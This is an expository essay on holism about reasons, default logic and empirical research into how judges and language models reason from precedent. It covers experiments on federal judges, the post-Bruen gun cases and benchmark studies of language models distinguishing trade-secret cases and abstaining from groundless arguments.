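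Holism about reasons is the view that a fact that is a reason for something in one setting may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. It opposes the view, which Jonathan Dancy attributes to the philosopher W. D. Ross, that a fact such as having made a promise always counts in the same direction, even if other facts outweigh it. The pleasure someone takes in an act usually counts in its favour, but in one of Dancy's examples a boy squashes worms for fun, and his pleasure makes the act worse. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, adds the example of telling the truth to a Gestapo agent, which would be regrettable even if he had only asked for the time.

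The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a joke to explain the vocabulary. The fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, that may defeat the reason, so that the humour no longer counts at all. A mood in the room that is too gloomy intensifies the reason. An appreciative audience is an enabler, a background condition without which the humour would not be a reason. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* reports Dancy's position that an enabler isn't part of the reason. We make the joke because it is funny, and the audience's good humour allows that fact to count as a reason.

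Under holism, some facts may happen to count the same way in every actual case, but they could have counted differently. Dancy used holism to argue for particularism, the much stronger view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles.

One objection is that the examples describe the reasons carelessly. Roger Crisp argues in *Ethics without reasons?* that Dancy's cases don't involve ultimate reasons. Perhaps the real reason to return a book is that somebody has a right to it, not that it was borrowed. That reason applies throughout the story, and it favors returning the book to the library. Crisp also finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action, which would explain what is wrong with squashing the worms.

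Other critics put the conditions into the reason itself, so that the whole reason for returning the book is "I borrowed it from someone entitled to lend it, who still wants it back, and so on". Such a reason always counts in the same direction. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a large bundle of facts may seldom occur twice. In law, this would confine every precedent to its own facts.

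### Rejected distinctions and caged dogs

If Kagan is right, a court that rejects a distinction in one case hasn't shown that the distinction is irrelevant in others. The recipient of the painting had to give it back although she had acted in good faith. Suppose the next recipient sold her painting and spent the money on a holiday before anyone discovered the theft. The courts have held only that good faith didn't save someone who still had the painting, so the beneficiary's lawyer would be wrong to say that they have already held it to be irrelevant. Good faith may matter much more once the money is gone, since a recipient who knew about the theft would have had no excuse for spending it.

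The reason model can accommodate this, because the spending is a new fact in the recipient's favour that the court can cite together with her good faith. Holism is harder for the model to accommodate, because the model assumes that each factor always favours the same side and that adding another factor on that side never weakens that side's case.

The passengers with animals show how this can go wrong. The crocodile case ranked risk above restraint. Suppose another passenger then won with a loose assistance dog, because her need for assistance outweighed the risk. The next passenger has a guide dog in a locked cage that nobody can open during the flight. Her case looks stronger than the last one because her assistance dog is also restrained, and the airline's only reason against her is the risk. The reason model and the result model both require the court to find for her. But a guide dog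 can't guide anybody from inside a locked cage, so her only remaining reason is restraint, which the crocodile case ranked below risk.

A lawyer would see this immediately, but the model can't represent it, because it records the cage as a point in the passenger's favour and has no way to record how the cage affects the other point.

### Principles that include their conditions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that it counts against principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a fact matters. "Borrowing a book is a reason to return it to the lender, unless the lender stole it" is a general principle, yet it makes borrowing a reason in some cases and not in others, as Dancy says. They read Kant as accepting both holism and principles, since he holds, on their reading, that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action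 if it is consistent with the moral law and doesn't count otherwise.

Dancy replied that if reasons behave as holists say, any principle that happened to fit them would be a cosmic accident. Whether he is right depends on why the reasons change. A borrower's duty to return a book to the lender rests on the lender's right to have it back, so it is no accident that the duty disappears if the lender stole the book. If we can explain every exception in this way, the exceptions will follow a pattern we can write down.

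However, the pattern has to be fairly simple. If each of n facts has a fixed direction, a complete list has n entries. If the direction of each fact can depend on which of the others are present, the list has n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries. For the six factors in the earlier example, this means 192 entries instead of 6. For CATO's 26 factors, it means about 872 million, which is too many for anyone to learn from decided cases.

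McKeever and Ridge use this to argue for principles. They say that people with good moral judgment reliably reach the right answer in new situations, and could hardly do so unless a limited number of facts served as reasons and a limited number of conditions affected those reasons in regular ways. Critics such as Mark Schroeder think this argument exaggerates how reliable anyone's judgment is, and point out that we learn plenty of other things without principles.

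There are also weaker kinds of principle. Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", so that no other principle overrides this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little take it to mean that lying is wrong in normal conditions. In a card game, the players have agreed to deceive one another, so the objection to lying never arises when they bluff, and no other duty has to outweigh honesty. Both proposals probably describe how people use moral rules better than a long list of exceptions does, but someone still has to judge whether anything else is relevant or whether conditions are normal.

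### Horty's defaults

John Horty, whose reason model assumes factors with fixed directions, had already worked out a logic without that assumption, most fully in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). He represents a reason as a default, a rule that tells us what to conclude from a fact unless something interferes. For the stolen book we need three:

1. If I borrowed the book from you, return it to you.
2. If the book belongs to the library, return it to the library.
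3. If you stole the book, disregard default 1.

A default is triggered when its condition holds. It is defeated if a stronger triggered default supports the opposite conclusion, and excluded if another triggered default takes it out of consideration, as default 3 does with default 1. While I know only that I borrowed the book, only default 1 is triggered, so I should return the book to you. When I learn about the theft, default 3 excludes default 1, so I should follow default 2 and return the book to the library.

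Ranking default 2 above default 1 would give the same answer without default 3, but I would still have some reason to return the book to you. Suppose the library has closed permanently and nobody else has a claim to the book, so default 2 no longer applies. Under the ranking, I would then have to return the book to you, even though you stole it. With default 3 excluding default 1, I have no reason to return it to you, which fits Dancy's description of the case.

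The same method works for the guide dog. Assistance and restraint each trigger a default in favour of admitting the animal, and risk triggers a default against. The decided cases rank assistance above risk and risk above restraint. We then add a default that says to disregard assistance if the animal is locked away from the person it is supposed to help. With the loose dog, the assistance default defeats the risk default and the passenger wins. With the caged dog, the assistance default is disregarded, the risk default defeats the restraint default, and the airline wins. We didn't have to list every combination of facts or change any earlier decision.

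When a reason reverses, as with the boy and the worms, we need two extra defaults, one to exclude his pleasure as a point in favour and another to count it against him. Horty concludes that holism is compatible with general rules, because the defaults stay the same from case to case and the facts of each case determine which ones count.

This is the best of the replies for anyone who reasons from precedent, because it explains how a factor can lose its force without making the earlier decision wrong. But it doesn't specify which exclusions to accept, so it gives a judge another way to avoid following a precedent. Under the reason model, a judge who dislikes the ruling on assistance dogs has to find a new fact in the airline's favour. If she can also use exclusions, she may say that almost any new fact, even one that seems to help the passenger, stops the need for assistance from counting.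 But an exclusion is general, so if she holds that a separate ticket for the dog has this effect, she and later courts will have to say the same about the next dog with a ticket.

### What a precedent still settles

We can measure this loss of constraint in the earlier six-factor example. There, the plaintiff's win on {p1, p2, d1} for the reason {p1} forced the outcome in 8 situations under the reason model. If p3 might cancel p1, the outcome is no longer forced in the 4 situations that contain p3. If p1 might have counted only because p2 enabled it, we also lose the 2 remaining situations without p2, which leaves 2. One of these lacks d1, and a determined holist could wonder whether even d1 was necessary for p1 to count. Without that situation, the precedent forces the outcome only when its facts are repeated exactly.

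Few people would accept this result, because it treats a bare possibility as a reason for doubt. Dancy allows that some facts have a default status. When pain isn't bad, something must explain why not, but when it is bad, we don't need a further explanation. If we treat the facts in a ratio the same way, the precedent settles all 8 situations until somebody names the fact that cancels p1 and explains how. Selim Berker has argued that the most radical particularists can't say what a reason is. They think no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, and he doubts that it then means anything to say that a fact "counts in favour" of an action.

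How much indeterminacy remains therefore depends on how often people can give such explanations and how often others accept them. An explanation is easy to give for the guide dog, because we know what guide dogs do. The cage would make no difference to a dog that barks to warn its owner of an epileptic seizure, and a judge could learn this from the dog's trainer. It is much harder to explain why parenthood and responsibility together create a duty that neither creates alone. The critic who makes this claim against Thomson has named the facts, as she should, and may explain that parents owe more to a child whose existence they risked than to a stranger. Thomson would answer that they owe the child nothing special until they have taken on its care. The two can agree about every fact in the case and still have nobody who could settle their disagreement as the trainer could settle the question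 about the dog.

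## What people do with competing precedents

Theories of precedent usually assume that a judge studies the decided cases and then reaches a result. Sceptics suspect that judges often decide who should win first, and then find that the cases supporting that side are the closer ones. A published opinion can't settle this, because it would read much the same either way. Researchers can test this in experiments by asking people about an analogy before they hear of the dispute, or by giving different judges different precedents.

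### A newspaper or a telephone

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) gave students an invented libel case. Jack Smith, who had invested in a software company called Quest, posted a gloomy message about its prospects on an online message board. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued Smith. Quest compared the internet to a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, and Smith compared it to a telephone system, which isn't. The two sides also disagreed about five other points, including whether the message was well founded and why Smith had posted it.

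The first experiment had 54 students. Before they heard of Quest, they rated the arguments, presented as separate questions about other people and companies, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon left six students who changed sides out of the main analysis. The other 48 split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet three-quarters of them rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

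At the start, students on both sides mildly agreed with both analogies, and those who liked one tended slightly to like the other too (a correlation of 0.28). After the verdict, the correlation was −0.65. Students who had decided for Quest now thought the internet was like a newspaper and not like a telephone, and those who had decided for Smith thought the opposite. Their views on the other arguments shifted similarly. On a combined score, where positive numbers favour Quest, the score of Quest's eventual supporters rose from 0.37 to 1.42, and that of Smith's fell from −0.20 to −1.56.

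People might adjust their opinions to defend a verdict they have already given. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and asked them to rate the arguments in the meantime. The ratings had already shifted almost as far as they eventually would. Holyoak and Simon conclude that the shift is part of reaching a decision. The evidence is slightly weaker because these students had to state a "preliminary leaning" before they rated the arguments. Six of the 30 later changed their minds, so the leanings weren't final, but people can fit arguments to a tentative leaning too.

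The third experiment varied Smith's character, which should have no bearing on what the internet resembles. Half of 64 students read that he had a history of constructive criticism, and the other half that he had a history of harming and libelling companies. In the first group, 28% sided with Quest, compared with 78% in the second. The description of Smith also changed how students rated the truth of his message and whether it had caused the collapse. Its effect on the newspaper and telephone analogies was in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). So the experiment shows that an irrelevant fact can change a person's judgments about other parts of a case, but it provides only weak direct evidence that the fact changes the choice of analogy.

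The students then judged a pay dispute at another internet company, where a bonus depended partly on whether the company was more like the local newspaper or the local telephone company. Those who had preferred one analogy in the libel case tended to prefer it again (a correlation of 0.45). An analogy that someone adopts because it suits one verdict can apparently carry over to the next case, much as a court's reason for a decision does.

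The students weren't necessarily cheating. Which likenesses matter depends on the question, as Goodman argued, and a student who has just read about a ruined company may have good reason to rethink what a message board is like. But everyone in the first experiment read the same facts, and their views moved in opposite directions. A judge whose views shift in this way will sincerely believe that the better analogy led her to the result, so the losing party can't infer much from her sincerity.

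Braman and Nelson (2007), in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, propose a more specific mechanism, in which a person's policy views change how similar a precedent looks to the current case. The effect should be greatest when the two cases are moderately similar, because it is hard to see a difference between nearly identical cases or a likeness between cases with almost nothing in common. They tested the model on undergraduates and law students, who read mock newspaper reports about discrimination disputes. If the model is right, the disputes most open to bias are also the ones people have most reason to litigate, since people don't need a court to tell them that two identical cases are alike.

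Judges have to write down their reasons, but this may not make them better at judging analogies. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, found that people who had to justify their ratings of analogies thought the analogies were sounder and were worse at telling good ones from bad. The participants weren't judges, though, and no opposing lawyer was attacking their reasons.

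### The general who sent supplies

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested 32 US federal judges on a fictional version of a real war-crimes appeal. The defendant, the most senior officer of a national army, had organised ammunition, fuel and salaries for a separate armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was attacking civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes. On appeal, the only question was whether the law also required his help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that it wasn't, so he had to go free if the law required this.

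Each judge had 50 minutes with the briefs, the agreed facts, the trial judgment, the statute and one earlier decision of the same appeals court. Some judges received *Vasiljević*, which favoured the defendant because it mentioned specific direction when defining aiding and abetting. Others received *Šainović*, which favoured the prosecution because it rejected specific direction as a requirement after a long discussion. The experimenters also varied the defendant, who was either Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret about the war, or Vuković, a Serb whose only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. A defendant's regret could properly affect his sentence but not his guilt.

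The table shows how many judges voted to uphold the conviction, calculated from the article's *Online Appendix* and the published totals.

| Defendant | *Vasiljević* (favours acquittal) | *Šainović* (favours conviction) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 |
| Total | 9 of 14 | 11 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

The conviction rate was 45 percentage points higher for the unpleasant Serb than for the regretful Croat. The precedent made almost no difference, and the small gap ran against the precedent. In a survey, law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent, policy and the statute, and did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics.

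In their reasons, judges handled the same precedent in opposite ways. The aider in *Šainović* had been at the scene and belonged to the same army as the killers. One judge distinguished the case on that ground and acquitted Horvat, who had been far away and did not command the unit. Another noticed the same difference but followed *Šainović* and convicted, reasoning that distance no longer mattered when people can communicate instantly and control events from far away. Of the judges who received *Vasiljević*, nine mentioned it in their reasons and seven of those declined to follow it, several because they considered its remark about specific direction dicta (comments that weren't necessary to the decision). These judges may have wanted to convict and looked for a way around the case. They may also have been right that the remark was dicta, since *Vasiljević* discussed aiding and abetting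 only to contrast it with a different kind of liability.

The experiment is hard to interpret mainly because neither precedent bound the judges on these facts as a higher court's ruling would have. Under Lamond's account or the reason model, a court may distinguish *Šainović* if the defendant's distance from the crimes gives him a better case, so a judge who did so was acting within both theories. But good analogies should at least tilt the result, and it is surprising that these precedents didn't.

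The sample is also very small. With 14 judges in one group and 18 in the other, a rough 95% confidence interval for the precedent's effect runs from about 30 points in the expected direction to 37 points in the opposite direction, so the experiment can't rule out a fairly large effect. Some of the recorded votes may also be wrong. The appendix lists three votes for acquittal as apparent mistakes, because the judges' reasons support conviction. Correcting them would reduce the gap between the defendants to about 40 points. Another judge was recorded by the computer as voting to acquit, but wrote only that there hadn't been enough time to form a judgment.

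### Seven countries and a car accident

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The total includes the American judges, so this isn't an independent replication. Some judges outside the United States received a third, much stronger precedent. It was a disguised version of the real decision in the same case, in which the appeals court had required specific direction on identical facts.

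Even that precedent had little effect. Judges who received it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who received *Šainović*, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The defendant's character made a difference of nine points (p = 0.06), far less than in the American sample, where chance had probably exaggerated the effect. The judges also saw an example prison term of 10, 25 or 40 years before setting one, and those who saw a longer example tended to give longer sentences. Judges from common-law countries, who are supposed to care most about precedent, didn't follow it more closely than the others. All the Indian judges who saw the decision on identical facts voted against it.

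Spamann and colleagues claim that the effect of precedent is not much larger than that of the two biases, not that it is zero. Their confidence interval leaves room for disagreement about what "not much larger" means. The odds ratio for conviction under *Šainović*, compared with the strongest precedent for acquittal, could be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.0. Suppose 75% of judges convict when they have the precedent for acquittal, which is odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 12 to 1, or 92%. The data therefore don't exclude a substantial effect, with precedent changing the result for one defendant in six. Most lawyers would expect a decision on identical facts to control the outcome, and the data make that unlikely.

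Judges might follow the law less closely and be swayed more by sympathy in an unfamiliar international court, so Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges an ordinary car accident case and 50 minutes to decide it. They varied the applicable law, whether it took the form of a precise rule or a looser standard, and how sympathetic the parties were. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. The original finding that judges were swayed by whether they liked the defendant has therefore not held up well. The finding that law had only a weak effect has held up better, although Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, point out that few experiments have tested the effect of law directly.

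Precedent also plainly works in some cases. Spamann and colleagues mention *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage. Every American court has since respected the ruling, including courts that had previously decided the other way. But everyone knows what the case stands for, and a lower court that defied it would expect to be reversed. *Obergefell* itself cited over 100 precedents, none directly on point. Spamann and colleagues suspect that in such cases precedents contribute more to the written opinion than to the decision.

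Judges' choice of precedents also depends on what they happen to find. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) tested this on real judgments. Law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases, and the experimenters used random assignment to measure the articles' influence. Judges cited a case more often when it had an article, and the wording of the articles influenced the wording of their opinions. Judges may have added the citations to decisions they would have made anyway, so the result doesn't show that the articles changed who won. But following the closest precedent is of limited use as a method if judges don't look at the same precedents.

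### Does legal training help?

In *Analogy Expertise and Experience*, Schauer and Spellman reject the view that legal analogy serves mainly to disguise lawmaking. If training teaches lawyers to judge similarity by legal categories, an experiment on undergraduates may reveal little about judges. A student asked to compare the internet with a telephone system has to invent a standard of comparison, while a libel lawyer already knows that it matters who controls what gets published.

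The best evidence for this view comes from *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* (2016), by Dan Kahan and colleagues. They recruited 253 judges and 800 members of the public, and found that both groups were divided along cultural lines on questions such as climate change and legalising marijuana. When given problems of statutory interpretation, the public answered in line with their cultural values, but the judges didn't. Nor did 217 lawyers, though 284 law students showed a bias only modestly weaker than the public's. Training and practice together seem to protect people from one kind of bias, at least when they are reading a statute.

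But *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) found the opposite pattern when it compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools on the war-crimes appeal. The students' decisions followed the precedent and not the defendant's character, while the judges' did the reverse.

The two results can both be true. Kahan and colleagues asked whether people's political loyalties distort how they read a legal text, while Spamann and Klöhn asked whether a weak precedent moves the outcome when one defendant is much nastier than the other. Students spend their days extracting rulings from cases and may give too much weight to any ruling put in front of them. A judge with twenty years' experience knows how easily one can call a remark dicta. On this reading, expertise includes skill at distinguishing precedents as well as at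 seeing which are close, so an expert may be less constrained by a weak precedent than a beginner. This explanation fits the judges' written reasons, but it doesn't explain why they treated the Croat and the Serb differently. (Researchers have since given the same appeal to language models.)

### Gun laws and their ancestors

Gun cases in American courts since 2022 amount to a much larger test, with real consequences. The Second Amendment protects a right to keep and bear arms. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the Supreme Court struck down New York's requirement that people show a special need before carrying a handgun in public. It also told lower courts to stop weighing a gun law's benefits against its burden on the right. If the Amendment's text covers what someone wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition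 of regulating guns. To defend a modern law, the government usually has to find old laws that resemble it. Courts compare the old laws with the new one much as they compare decided cases, although the old laws are statutes rather than precedents.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, quoted Sunstein on the objection that everything resembles everything else. He took from Schauer and Spellman the point that anyone drawing an analogy needs a measure of which similarities matter. The two he named were how and why a law burdens the right to armed self-defence. He wrote that the government needed "a well-established and representative historical analogue", but not a "historical twin".

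The next major case showed how much this left open. Federal law bans people under certain domestic violence restraining orders from having guns. Zackey Rahimi, who was under such an order for assaulting his girlfriend, challenged the ban. The government cited old surety laws, which made people suspected of future violence post a bond, and laws against going armed to terrify others. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for Rahimi because it found none of the government's examples close enough. The Supreme Court reversed in 2024, eight to one. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the two kinds of law together, reasoning that the surety laws were meant to prevent violence by people who threatened it, and that the laws against going armed allowed imprisonment, a heavier burden than temporarily losing one's guns. He said that the Court's cases did not describe "a law trapped in amber", and that a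 modern law need only be consistent with the principles behind the old ones.

Thomas, who wrote the test, was the only dissenter. He thought the surety laws imposed a far smaller burden, since people who posted a bond kept their guns, and that the laws against going armed dealt with a different problem. He and the other eight justices disagreed about whether the same old statutes were close enough because they disagreed about how generally to describe a tradition, as with the snail in *Donoghue*. The tradition covers Rahimi if it is described as "the law may disarm people who threaten others", but not if it is described as "the law may demand a bond from them".

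Lower courts continued to disagree after *Rahimi*. Bryan Range had lost his right to own a gun because in 1995 he pleaded guilty to lying to get food stamps. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that the ban on gun possession by convicted criminals was unconstitutional as applied to him. The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider in light of *Rahimi*, and in December 2024 the appeals court reached the same result. A few months earlier the appeals court in St. Louis, also reconsidering an earlier decision, had upheld the ban for people convicted of felonies without examining each person's crime. Both courts considered early laws that disarmed whole groups thought to be disloyal or dangerous. The Philadelphia court found those laws too different from a ban on a man who had lied about his income, while the St. Louis court read them as examples of a general power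 to disarm categories of people.

These cases only partly support the sceptics. After *Bruen*, judges who had spent a decade weighing costs and benefits began reading eighteenth-century statutes instead. The ruling changed the question they asked, though it had much less control over how they answered it.

The success rate of challenges across many courts can't measure how much the competing analogies leave open. *One Year Post-Bruen* (2024), by Eric Ruben, Rosanna Smart and Ali Rowhani-Rahbar, analysed the first year's opinions statistically, and most of the challenges to gun laws had failed. Challengers would win 20% of their cases, for example, if a fifth of the challenged laws were clearly invalid and every judge would say so. They would also win 20% if each judge had a 20% chance of striking down any law, but then two judges hearing the same challenge would disagree 32% of the time (2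 × 0.2 × 0.8). The success rate also depends on who brings the challenges. A criminal defendant loses little by adding a constitutional argument, so many weak claims can push the rate down even if the outcomes of strong ones are unpredictable.

Disagreement about the same law, as between the two appeals courts, is better evidence. Spamann and colleagues note that inconsistency between judges who decide the same case sets a lower bound on indeterminacy and error combined. It can't separate the two, because one of the courts may simply be wrong. The courts may also have seen different evidence, since *Bruen* lets a court rely on the historical record the parties compile, and one government lawyer may find a statute that another misses. Agreement wouldn't prove that the old laws had settled the matter either. Judges who all think that violent men shouldn't have guns will probably find an analogue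 for that, and may do so even if the historical evidence is weak.

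## How well language models distinguish cases

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal from the experiments on federal judges. They again varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, so the model behaved like the law students rather than the judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner contrasted "formalist" decision-makers with "realist" ones. GPT-4o looks like a formalist on this appeal, since formalists follow legal rules strictly, while fairness or sympathy can also sway realists.

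This is good evidence that the precedent affected the decisions, because the experimenters changed the precedent and the decisions changed with it. But neither precedent was binding, and the key remark in *Vasiljević* was arguably dicta, so GPT-4o didn't necessarily show skill by following precedent more readily than the judges did. It may have gone along with whichever decision it received. Researchers could test this by giving it a decision that a later court has overruled, or one about a different question. If the verdicts moved just as far, the model would be responding to the presence of a precedent and not to its authority. Running one model many times is also more like having one student repeat the same exam than like asking many judges.

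### Finding the distinctions that matter

Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models identify distinctions that can justify not following a precedent. They used three tasks, each with 253 pairs of invented trade secrets cases. Every case had four of CATO's 26 factors. In the first task, the model had to list all the distinctions between a new case and a precedent. In the second, it had to judge the role of a single distinction. In the third, it had to find every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and nobody can downplay. A conventional program worked out the correct answers from the definitions.

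All six models listed the distinctions perfectly. The table shows how they did on the other two tasks. Its middle column is a calculation, not a result from the study.

| Model | Judging one distinction | Four in a row at that rate | Finding all the significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 72% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 54% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 78.7% | 38% | 34.0% |
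| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 35% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 18% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 30.0% | 1% | 0.0% |

The third task gave no partial credit. A model that found every significant distinction but added one that wasn't significant scored nothing for that pair. Scores would therefore fall even if the models judged each distinction as well as before. GPT-5 was right about a single distinction 92.1% of the time, so it should get four right in a row 0.921⁴ of the time, or about 72%. (Four is the number in an example that Zhang and colleagues analyse in detail.)

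This explains most of the drop for the reasoning version of Qwen3 but not for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions, and even with eight, GPT-5 should have scored about 52%, more than twice its actual score. The calculation assumes that the two tasks were equally hard, which may be false because the researchers tailored the pairs to each task. It also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in a few difficult pairs, more of the other pairs should be completely right, which would make GPT-5's low score even harder to explain. Most likely, GPT-5 judges a distinction less accurately when it has to deal with several at once. If so, a lawyer using it would do better to ask about each distinction separately.

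The scores for single distinctions are harder to interpret. According to the paper, a model had to be right both about whether a lawyer could emphasise the distinction and about whether anyone could downplay it. But under the prompt in the appendix, the model had to say only whether the distinction was significant. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing would score about 50%, so 64.8% would be poor and 30% would be worse than guessing.

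Zhang and colleagues stress that the models generally produced more reasoning tokens (pieces of text generated while working towards an answer) when they were wrong. On single distinctions, GPT-5 averaged 3,081 tokens for correct answers and 4,456 for wrong ones. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens for its wrong answers on both tasks, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference on the third task was only 27 tokens in about 15,000. The pattern also doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, since hard problems take longer and lead to more mistakes anyway. A better test would be to give a model the same problem many times and see whether its longer attempts did worse. Comparing the two versions of Qwen3 suggests that some reasoning helps a great deal, because the version without it never found a complete set.

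One of gpt-oss-120b's mistakes involved the pair of cases with the identical product and the invasive techniques. It wrongly labeled the identical product a significant distinction because it missed the link from the invasive techniques to improper conduct.

The models had the legal knowledge they needed but failed to carry out a long procedure accurately. They were given the factors, the definitions, a procedure and a worked example, as well as CATO's hierarchy for the second and third tasks. The researchers' own program carried out the procedure accurately. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current ones, and a model that can write and run code could presumably write a similar program. Even a perfect score would show only agreement with a hierarchy that somebody else drew up. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary legal questions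 may hide the models' weakness with long procedures, because a model can adapt a solution it has seen in training.

### Recognising the facts in a story

Clients describe what happened to them rather than listing legal factors. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, investigated whether models represent these factors internally when they process an ordinary description. They used three small open models and several thousand short invented passages, such as one about a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the numbers inside a model whether a passage contained a given factor.

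For all 26 factors and all three models, the classifier ranked a passage with the factor above one without it at least 99.8% of the time. However, a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages did nearly as well, so the result doesn't show that the models represent a legal concept separately from its usual wording.

Zhang and Ashley also looked for the single internal feature that best predicted each factor. In the smallest model, the same feature best predicted two different factors: that someone could have discovered the information by taking the product apart, and that the defendant had done so. Lawyers need to keep these separate because a defendant who took the product apart got the information honestly, while one who merely could have done so may still have stolen it. The classifier that used all of the model's internal numbers could still identify each factor,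 so the model did contain the information needed to separate them. To find out whether the models use that information when they write an argument, researchers would have to suppress or amplify a feature and see whether the argument changed.

### Arguing when no precedent fits

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, asked eight models to each write all three turns of debates like HYPO's. For each debate, the model received the factors of a new case and two precedents. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracted the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and the researchers compared them with the original lists.

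The accuracy score was one minus the number of invented facts divided by the total number of facts in the three cases. In the standard test, scores ranged from 91.4% to 99.6%. Each case had about twelve factors, or about 36 across the three, so a score of 97% means roughly one false fact per debate, and 91.4% means about three. Even GPT-4o, the most accurate model, made about one such mistake in every eight debates. In one debate, it claimed that the defendant knew the information was confidential in both the new case and the precedent, although this factor was missing from the precedent. This is a serious mistake in an argument by analogy because the argument depends on the similarity that the model invented.

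The models also left out many facts. In the standard test, GPT-4o mentioned 85% of the facts and GPT-4o mini only 42%. Some omissions were plainly errors. In one rebuttal, Llama 3 8B failed to point out that the new plaintiff had placed outsiders under confidentiality restrictions and the plaintiff in the defendant's precedent had not. But the percentages count every fact in all three cases, and a good advocate leaves out facts that don't help, so a lower score can sometimes mean a better argument.

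In the hardest test, the new case shared no factors with either precedent, and the models were instructed to report this and stop.

| Model | Stopped when no precedent fitted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 56.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 23.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout | 0.0% |

The DeepSeek model once wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had nothing in common, then listed two common factors that didn't exist. More often, the groundless arguments relied on facts that were in the new case but had no counterpart in the precedent, so a check for invented facts would have missed most of them.

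GPT-4o's good result didn't carry over to a similar experiment. In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, Zhang and Ashley (2025) gave it 90 problems in which no precedent fitted, and it never abstained from arguing. The cases were shorter, with about five factors each, and the set-up was different. Such details apparently matter a great deal, so the 86.7% is not a reliable guide to how the model would do with another prompt.

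Another test used precedents that shared a fact with the new case but had been decided against the side that was supposed to cite them. For example, a plaintiff with a confidentiality agreement might be given a precedent in which the plaintiff also had one but lost. The four models, each working alone, argued from such precedents at least 98.9% of the time. A prompt that told them to stop if they had no grounds for an argument reduced this only to 91% for the two models that improved most.

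A separate checker helped much more. After each draft, a model compared the argument with the lists of facts and could stop the debate. The rate of stopping rose to 73–92% when the precedents had gone the wrong way, and to 13–88% when they shared no facts with the case. The checker doesn't seem to have stopped many good arguments. When the precedents did support an argument, the models with a checker still mentioned 89–97% of the facts. A debate that stops at once contains none, so wrongful stops of that kind can't have affected more than about one problem in nine. But the checker's instructions spelled out both conditions for stopping, so its success doesn't show that the models would notice a bad precedent unprompted. Once the facts are in lists, a few lines of ordinary code can also check whether two cases share one.

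### Why a fluent distinction proves little

Some badly supported arguments are easy to catch by checking their citations. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator did this and found that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of their references to laws. This kind of check misses other errors. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real source must also support the particular claim in the relevant court and at the relevant date. For example, a dissenting opinion may contain exactly the right words but have no authority.

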